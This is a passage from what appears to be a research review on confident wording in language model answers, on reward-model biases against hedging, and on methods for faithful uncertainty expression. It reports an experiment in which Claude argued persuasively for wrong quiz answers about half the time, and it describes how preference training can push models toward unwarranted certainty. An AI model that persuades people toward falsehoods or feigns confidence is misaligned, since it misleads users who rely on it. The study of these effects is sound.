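Quiz takers who chatted with Claude were 78.9% confident in their answers on average, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone. But they were slightly less accurate, at about 69% overall, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

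A follow-up with 559 new participants tested DeepSeek v3. Its overall compliance rate of 62.6% was not significantly higher than the human persuaders' 59.3% on the same types of question, but it did better than the humans when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

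### Which words went with compliance

People used hedges roughly 40% more often than Claude and DeepSeek, but used fewer maximizers. The pattern for boosters was unclear. Claude used significantly fewer of them than people, whereas Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek as using both boosters and maximizers heavily.

To find out whether such differences explain Claude's advantage, Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis. It estimates two links and multiplies them:

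$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is how much more of a feature Claude's messages contain than people's, and $b$ is how much compliance rises with each extra unit of that feature. For maximizers, $a$ was 0.15 per 100 words and $b$ was 10.4 points, so the indirect effect was about 1.5 points of compliance.

Hedges did not predict compliance with either model, so the hedging gap explained none of the difference in compliance. Boosters did not predict compliance in the comparison with Claude, but had a small positive effect of about 1 point in the comparison with DeepSeek. When the analysis included maximizers, boosters, hedges, emotional tone and length together, only maximizers had a significant indirect effect for Claude, accounting for 1.4 points of the total difference of 7.9.

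Length remains a plausible explanation for the advantage, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14. Liu and colleagues infer that length is not enough by itself, but this is doubtful because its effect was estimated so imprecisely. The estimate was 4.8 points, more than three times that for maximizers, but the true value could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

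The maximizers may not be what persuaded quiz takers. At about 700 words per quiz, an extra 0.15 per 100 words is roughly one more "absolutely" or "completely" over all ten questions. A single word seems unlikely to have had much influence, and Liu and colleagues accept that maximizers may be a proxy for other features they did not measure. Causation could also run the other way, if a persuader writes "absolutely" because a quiz taker already agrees. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they varied who did the persuading, not the words.

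The lists also omit "definitely", an obvious marker of certainty, although Liu and colleagues give it as an example of a maximizer when they discuss the result. Claude writes it five times in two of the conversations they publish.

### What readers believe about a model's accuracy

Ordinary explanations could mislead readers too, and this matters because few chatbot answers are meant to win an argument. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people in the United States read a model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants would not have known the exam answers, so they had to judge by the explanation.

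Steyvers and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. They compared this with readers' confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

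Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on this sample, however the answers were worded. This problem doesn't affect the discrimination gap, because a reader's general optimism doesn't change how well they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

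The second experiment varied the wording directly, giving another 179 participants explanations in three lengths and with three levels of confidence. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" (UC Irvine, 2025). Readers' confidence rose significantly at each level. It was also higher for longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This supports the suspicion that length contributed to Claude's persuasiveness.

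Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. Readers therefore respond to certainty markers in the right direction, at least when the marker comes at the start of the answer and the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

### Reliance in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked how often readers act on wrong answers that are strongly worded. They first had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. The prompts required a certainty marker in every answer, so the results do not show how often models use such markers unprompted.

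For the reader experiment, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers multiplied the share of people who relied on strongly worded openings by the share of strongly worded exam answers that were wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

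| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The product is only a rough guide to real risk. It combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography answers, and it assumes that people are as likely to trust wrong answers as right ones. That was inevitable here because participants never saw the answers.

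The risk is almost 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. More of this difference comes from the model, whose error rate was 1.32 times as high, than from readers, whose reliance was 1.19 times as high. The higher error rate largely reflects GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Japanese (77% against 81% on the exam questions overall), rather than a special tendency to sound certain when wrong.

GPT-4o used weak markers, or hedges, in 59% of its Japanese answers. Surprisingly, the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. Hedges are common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness rather than as a warning. Like intensifiers, hedges become less informative when they are used routinely.

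### When emphasis backfires

Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's...". This may be because strengtheners remind readers that the answer could be doubted. If so, deleting "definitely" from a wrong answer could make it more convincing.

Confident speakers can seem more credible at first but lose that advantage once their claims prove false, according to experiments by Tenney and others (2007) and by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013). Liu and colleagues, who cite these experiments, report results that fit this pattern. Claude's compliance rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about 1 point with each question. The decline was significant only for questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

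Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%). Knowing that the partner was an AI may not explain the drop, because about half of those with a human partner wrongly believed it was an AI, and they complied about as much as the others. Repetitive phrasing is another possible reason, since readers who notice a persuasive tactic may start to resist it. A newer Claude model counted repeated rhetorical features in the conversations and found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek, compared with 3.1 for people.

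These experiments all varied or measured expressed certainty, or compared whole styles of writing. Bennett and Goodman's price experiment is still the most direct test of intensifiers, but it measured what people inferred from a phrase, not whether they believed the writer.

Miletić and Falk tested more directly how a model's style affects readers' judgement. They asked 20 experts to rate human passages and GPT-3.5's improved versions of them for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. The experts found the improved versions clearer and more exciting overall, though they also expressed negative attitudes towards the use of language models. GPT-3.5 had changed grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure together, so emphatic words may have contributed little to the higher excitement ratings.

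## Whether human feedback rewards emphatic wording

The evidence only partly supports the suspicion that human feedback makes language models word their answers more confidently. If confident wording makes raters trust an answer, they may also prefer it, and training will then make such wording more common. Raters, reward models and AI judges do mostly penalise hedged answers, but there is little evidence that they prefer emphatic answers to plain ones, and several tests found that they prefer the plain ones.

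### From choices to scores

A rater usually sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The reward model must then give each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write as

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

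Here $W(Q,R)$ is the score of answer $R$ to question $Q$. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the quantity that training minimises, which is the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(W(Q,R_{\text{chosen}}) - W(Q,R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

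The reward model's loss on a pair is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss does not depend on why the rater made the choice. Suppose two answers differ only in the word "incredibly", and 52.4% of raters choose the one that contains it. The score gap that best fits these choices is $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096.

Such a small gap can still have a large effect, because a second stage of training pushes the language model towards high scores. This stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best balance between score and penalty is

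$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{W(y)/\beta}$$

The table applies this to the pair with and without "incredibly".

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Use of "incredibly" if it began at 50% | Use of "incredibly" if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 55% |

If the model starts out using the word half the time, a weight of 1 leads it to use the word exactly as often as raters chose it. With a weight of 0.02, the model uses the word almost every time, even if raters chose it only 52% of the time. Answer length is a real example of such amplification. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Eisenstein and others found that preference training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data.

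A reward model can also distort people's preferences before this second stage begins. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, then compared which versions people and reward models chose. The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, so people slightly disliked features that the reward model favored. Findings about human raters therefore may not hold for reward models, or vice versa.

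### What raters prefer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded by adding an instruction that raters could not see. They told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one version and to give a cautious and uncertain answer in another. They collected 1,500 answers, which summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do things. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they were.

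Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear, since answers may sound assertive because they are good. The effect of the instructions is more informative. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings only slightly, while the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in a separate experiment refusal lowered ratings more than any other fault. Some of the drop in ratings may therefore be due to refusals rather than hedging.

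The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error and used their own judgements as the standard. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more. A rater who makes these mistakes would sometimes choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one, even without consciously preferring confidence.

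These results concern the assertiveness of whole passages. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined certainty markers in the preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, although the researchers had expected them to be more common in the chosen texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%, respectively. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

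Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The second claim is safer than the first. Plain text beat both strengthened and hedged text by about the same margin, so under the Bradley–Terry formula strengthened and hedged text should roughly tie, but strengthened text won. The answers in these pairs differed in much more than their markers, which may explain the inconsistency. The hedged answers may also have been worse, because models tend to be wrong more often when they hedge.

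### Favoured words that are mostly not emphatic

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward tested whether raters' preferences explain why models overuse words such as "delve". They identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. They asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

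The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), had a better design. Juzek and Ward first compared how two versions of Llama 3.2, one with preference training and one without, continued 9,853 medical abstracts. The words whose use rose most with preference training were "nuanced", "nuance" as a verb, "firstly", "reliance" and "generalizability". Juzek and Ward then built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. They recruited participants in countries such as Nigeria and the Philippines because companies often hire raters in the Global South.

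In 4,039 choices, participants picked the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The main test gave p < 0.01, but it treated the choices as independent even though each participant made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They present its result, a share of 0.524 with a z value of 33.2, as confirmation, but that z value compares the share with zero, and the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The standard error is 0.524/33.2, or about 0.016, so the share is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If participants had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight.

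Even a firm result would be weak evidence about intensifiers, because few of the words are emphatic and the researchers removed texts containing the best-known AI words, including "groundbreaking". The effect also varied from word to word. Participants chose the version with more of the words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs.

### How reward models score plain, strengthened and hedged answers

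Zhou and colleagues had the open reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. The replies opened in 30 common ways, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these averages were the scores of single answers, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that 96% of raters prefer the plain answer to the strengthened one, and 94% prefer the strengthened answer to the hedged one. Those margins are far larger than the 9% and 8% in the datasets. The score also drops more from plain to strengthened (3.21 points) than from strengthened to hedged (2.68), so training on this reward model would discourage "I'm certain it's" as well as "I think it's".

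Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence ratings instead of words. They attached ratings from 0 to 10 to answers from a standard test set, with a prompt that explained the scale. When the same good answer had a high rating in one version and a low rating in another, the reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence version higher in 89. For bad answers, the counts were 2,598 and 374. ArmoRM scored the bad answer above the good one in 8% of pairs without ratings, and in 59% when the bad answer had a high rating and the good answer had a low one.

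The effect was weaker in Tülu 2 DPO, a chat model whose training method lets it also serve as a reward model. It scored answers higher with the high confidence rating than with the low one about 60% of the time, whether the answers were good or bad. Neither result shows that stated confidence raises the score, because Leng and colleagues compared high ratings only with low ones, not with the same answer without a rating. A penalty for "Confidence: 2" would produce the same counts as a bonus for "Confidence: 9".

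### Hedges in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. The fifth, which Zhou and colleagues had used, did no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to school mathematics problems of ordinary length.

The researchers set out how an ideal reward model would rank four kinds of answer. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty, the ranking is

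$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A little algebra shows why this would teach a model to hedge in the right places. Let $a = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be the cost of hedging a correct answer, and $b = r(I+U) - r(I)$ the benefit of hedging an incorrect one. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, hedging raises the expected score when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

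The model should hedge when its chance of being right is below 50% if $a$ and $b$ are equal, and below 75% if $b$ is three times as large as $a$.

All five reward models tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, so $b$ was usually negative. They also gave higher scores to direct answers when the answer was correct. In that case, hedging lowers the expected score however unsure the model is. A hedged correct answer could even score below a direct incorrect one. When Fein and colleagues added the hedge only to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Their example of a hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", expresses considerable doubt, and a lighter word such as "probably" might lower the score less.

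The penalty proved fairly easy to reduce. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, its activations, before it calculates a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, $\mathbf{p}$, is a direction that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of any new answer:

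$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

For a list of two numbers, let $\mathbf{h} = (5, 0)$ and $\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The overlap $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is 3, so at full strength ($\alpha = 1$) the new list is $(3.2, -2.4)$. This list has no overlap with $\mathbf{p}$, so the final score can no longer depend on that direction.

The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Direct answers still scored higher when a reward model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but hedged answers now scored higher when it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the correction did little harm to their overall performance.

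A similar correction for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" had mixed results. Fein and colleagues measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with whether the reward model had picked the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The correction evidently removed useful information from the second model's preferences among the labels. These tests confirm that reward models penalize hedges, but none included strengtheners, so they don't show whether a word like "definitely" raises an answer's score.

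### When a language model does the judging

Some preference datasets now use language models in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a test of whether certainty markers affect such judges. In one part, each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer to an instruction. GPT-4o had added common strengtheners or hedges to the answers, and people had checked its edits. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

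| Judge | No markers | Wrong answer strengthened | Right answer strengthened | Right answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 84.1% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 93.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

All five judges rated an answer less favorably when it contained a strengthener, and the penalty for a hedge was about twice as large or larger. Clumsy wording may be part of the reason. For example, one of the benchmark's strengthened answers states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", wording that a careful editor would also mark down.

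The pattern was less regular in the other part of the test, where the judge was given one answer at a time along with a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 91.2% with strengtheners and 73.7% with hedges. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of them with hedges (88.5%) than without (86.5%).

Nine people did a version of this second task, and the markers barely affected their accuracy, which was 87.3% for both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they had the reference answer and only had to check for a match. Raters who supply training data often have no reference answer, so they have more reason to rely on tone.

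The penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who chose between models this way would select against honest expressions of doubt.

### Models before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, and so did the version of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned only on example answers. The models with preference training used more strengtheners than hedges.

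A penalty on hedges could produce this reversal alone, so the reversal doesn't by itself show that training rewards strengtheners. Most of the prompts asked the model to express its certainty, and a model that has learned to avoid hedges but must include some marker can only use a strengthener. The reward model's scores fit this explanation, since strengtheners scored well above hedges but well below plain statements. The results from the nine chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested with 49 prompts fit it too. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5% of answers contained any marker. With the other prompts, an average of 20% contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. Only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right.

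The confidence ratings that models give as numbers also change with preference training. Leng and colleagues asked two models, before and after this training, to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The ratings varied before the training and were mostly high after it. Both models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Evidence on whether human feedback rewards assertiveness in whole passages is only preliminary. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B in answers of equal quality. The comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the models come from different companies, differ in size and data, and Command had also learned from preference scores by a different method. Llama 2 was also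 not always the more assertive model. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command gave a recipe, while Llama 2 warned that making it at home could be "a bit tricky" and might not be legal everywhere. Safety training presumably explains that caution, which shows that feedback can encourage some kinds of hedge while discouraging others.

### Why a penalty on hedges is enough to mislead

If training removed hedges without adding strengtheners, answers would become plainer, and readers treat plain answers as confident. In an experiment like the one by Rathi and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States the openings of replies from an imaginary AI called Marvin. Participants relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening was either strengthened or plain. When it was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

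In three further versions, new groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When Marvin's markers always matched its accuracy, participants made the right decision in 97% of rounds. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised this figure.

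In the second version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, although the markers were reliable by then. They also began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. In the third version, Marvin instead hedged five right answers, and participants made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Needless hedging thus harmed decisions more at first, but false confidence had the more lasting effect. A rater who compares two answers once would not see that lasting effect.

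### Emphasis that does not concern certainty

Hardly any of this research isolates the effect of words such as "incredibly". Bharadwaj and colleagues studied flattery, but their example of a flattering answer also contains intensifiers, telling the user that it is "truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". People chose flattering versions over ordinary ones about half the time, whereas AI judges such as GPT-4o chose them about 75% to 85% of the time. The flattering versions combine intensifiers with praise and agreement, so the effect of the intensifiers alone is unknown, but the result gives some reason to suspect that AI judges favor emphatic wording more than people do.

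*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models gave higher scores to more positive single words, and that scores rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. This pattern could favour "superb" over "good". But the words were scored as replies to a request for the "greatest thing ever", so an extremely positive word was also a more fitting reply.

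Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. The phrase was also favoured in preference data and by open reward models. It is a less emphatic contrast than the "not X, but Y" construction that Boggia counted, so this result does not show that stronger contrasts are also rewarded. The preference data also can't prove that answers were chosen because they contained the phrase, since they may differ from the others in other ways.

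Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the cause is how raters work. A rater sees one answer, in which a single contrast may look thoughtful, and never sees the hundred other answers that contain the same contrast. If they are right, the same could apply to intensifiers, where one "incredibly" might help an answer but overuse would make answers worse for readers who see the word constantly.

Studies disagree on whether reward models favour exclamation marks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a preference for them among known biases of reward models, and credits the finding to Zhang and others. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, cite work by Zhang and others for a reward model that disfavoured them. In their own test of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, bold type, which adds emphasis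 without changing what a sentence claims, was the only one of seven kinds of formatting that raised scores across a broad mix of prompts.

The main part of that study was an automated search for biases nobody had thought to look for. A language model examined answers and their scores and proposed features that the reward model might favour. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, and the search kept and varied the most promising candidates. Wang and colleagues ended with 17 candidates, ten of which passed a final statistical test. The 17 included triple spaces between words, the closing phrase "Hope this helps!" and uncited quotations from officials, but none concerned intensifiers, superlatives or certainty markers.

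The automated search did not list a bias toward emphatic wording, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The search counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavoured it, so it would have discarded any emphatic wording that both models favoured. It also covered only one reward model and found candidates in only 7 of 20 topics. Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model penalised hedges, and the search did not list that penalty either.

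## Trials of ways to make the wording fit

Preference training seems to discourage hedging, so most remedies are meant to restore hedges where a model is unsure. Fein and colleagues did this indirectly, by reducing reward models' bias against hedged answers. Other researchers have changed the prompt, trained the model further or rewritten its finished answers, and one group replaced doubtful claims with vaguer ones. The trials deal almost entirely with certainty, and most used a language model in place of a human reader.

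### Asking the model to hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested prompts on 16 models, using questions from ten collections. They scored the answers with the faithfulness measure from Yona and colleagues, which gives every level of confidence equal weight. Without a request to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The researchers then tried four simple requests to express uncertainty. With the best request for each model and collection, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62, and no wording was consistently better than the others. They also tried more elaborate strategies on five models. These twelve strategies, which included step-by-step instructions and a promised reward, raised the models' averages by at most 0.08.

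The researchers' own solution, also called MetaFaith, is a longer instruction written by another model. It describes the answering model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness, which they call crucial, and kept the hedges, GPT-4o mini still reached 0.68 or 0.69, and all four models in this comparison kept at least half of their improvement.

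People judged the MetaFaith answers better than those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons. These comparisons did not show whether people inferred the right level of confidence from the answers.

Liu and colleagues also report that two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy made the wording far less faithful, with scores as low as 0.10. That result is hard to interpret because the worst possible score at a confidence of $c$ is the smaller of $c$ and $1-c$, which averages 0.25 over all levels of confidence. A score of 0.10 therefore suggests that the average left out some levels.

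### Training on the model's own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned the model itself. They first had it answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. They measured confidence in an answer as the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, and used a list of nine phrases to put that share into words. A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and they then trained the first model on the results.

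Suppose six of ten answers say that a bridge opened in 1932 and the other four each give a different year. Each answer of 1932 matches five of the other nine (56%), which the list turns into "likely". An answer of 1935 matches none, so the training text becomes "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1935." The method can teach a model to express its uncertainty, but it never checks which year is right, so a model that consistently gives the same false date will learn to call it certain.

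This training raised the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other collections, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, but the accuracy test was lenient. An answer counted as right if it contained the right name, even if the name came after "It is impossible that".

The first three rows of the next table give calculated scores for models whose wording does not depend on their confidence, and the other rows give results on PopQA.

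| Wording | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Certainty chosen at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always 50% sure | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple request to hedge | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini, MetaFaith prompt | 0.75 |
| OLMo2 13B, simple request to hedge | 0.58 |
| OLMo2 13B, trained to hedge | 0.78 |
| OLMo2 13B, trained to give a number instead | 0.81 |

The trained model used phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain", but its score was only slightly higher than that of a model that sounded 50% sure of everything.

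More than half of its PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". Only 22% of the answers were right, so considerable doubt was appropriate, but "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us" is a strange answer to the question of who directed it. The list assigns "impossible" to any confidence up to 10%, whereas the average probability given to the word in Mosteller and Youtz's collection is 1%. The training also sometimes added needless hedges. Faithfulness fell for 94 of the 932 test questions, and it fell most where the model had been confident and a flat statement would have fitted.

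Eikema and colleagues also tried a different list of phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and got 0.80. However, they had changed the examples in the judge model's prompt to match the new list, so the prompt indicated roughly what each phrase was supposed to mean. The choice of phrases may matter more to ordinary readers, who have no such examples and whom the study did not test.

A prescribed list of phrases also doesn't help if the model picks the wrong one, as most of the models tested by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did. Stating the underlying numbers in the prompt did not correct this, but it made the choices vary less between subjects such as floods and gambling.

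### Numbers first, words afterwards

The version of OLMo2 that gave a number gave it instead of a phrase, so its result does not show whether readers do better with both. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use numbers as an intermediate step in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They object that fixed sentence templates produce repetitive hedges. They also write that metacognitive prompting reduces accuracy, although several of the same researchers report in the MetaFaith paper that it largely preserved accuracy.

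In the first stage, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the scores match the consistency of its repeated answers, with further rewards for accuracy. The model must also predict what share of its scores will match. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual share, the quality of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

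When an answer is more faithful than the average attempt at the same question, the training multiplies that advantage by $1+Z$. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. If the model predicts 90% and the actual share is 50%, the multiplier is 1.84, so even a poor prediction nearly doubles the weight of a good answer. Reported improvements over ordinary reinforcement learning are up to 63%.

In the second stage, another model turns the scores into hedges suited to the audience, so changing the audience requires no retraining. Human judges compared these hedges with those of the strongest rival method on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability, and preferred them 96% of the time on average. But a natural hedge can still mislead readers about how likely a claim is to be true, so the win rate is weak evidence of calibration.

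### Rewarding what readers can predict

An older study, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), made the reader's inference part of the training. Llama 2 7B first wrote several paragraphs on the same topic. Claude 2 then merged these into one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to write such paragraphs directly.

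Reinforcement learning followed. A simulated reader saw a paragraph $z$ and a related question $x$, then gave a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability $f(x,z)_y$ given to the right answer $y$:

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

Suppose a model's first choice between two diagnoses is right 60% of the time. If it states the diagnosis flatly and the reader becomes 95% sure, the average reward is $0.6\ln 0.95 + 0.4\ln 0.05$, or about −1.23. If it conveys 60% confidence and the reader accepts this, the average is −0.67. The average reward is highest when the forecast matches the true probability, so exaggerating or hedging too much lowers it.

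Band and colleagues then had crowdworkers read the model's paragraphs and forecast the answers to trivia questions, after being told to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of people who read paragraphs from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. This is more relevant evidence than a preference between two answers, because it measures what readers believed. But many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, so the result is weaker evidence about words such as "probably".

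The training also did not tone down emphatic praise. In a sample biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence to one claim about his career and 50% to another, then expressed certainty that he had "a profound impact" on the sport's cars. The researchers removed subjective claims before scoring the biographies, so "profound" could not count as an error.

Band and colleagues did not test quantifiers or intensifiers, but the same reward could in principle cover quantifiers. If a model were asked what share of participants had side effects and the correct answer was 15%, "almost no" would earn a poor reward. To cover an intensifier such as "incredibly", researchers would first have to find a question with a checkable answer.

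### Rewriting the finished answer

Yeh and colleagues leave the model unchanged and edit what it has written. Their method, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, represents confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters:

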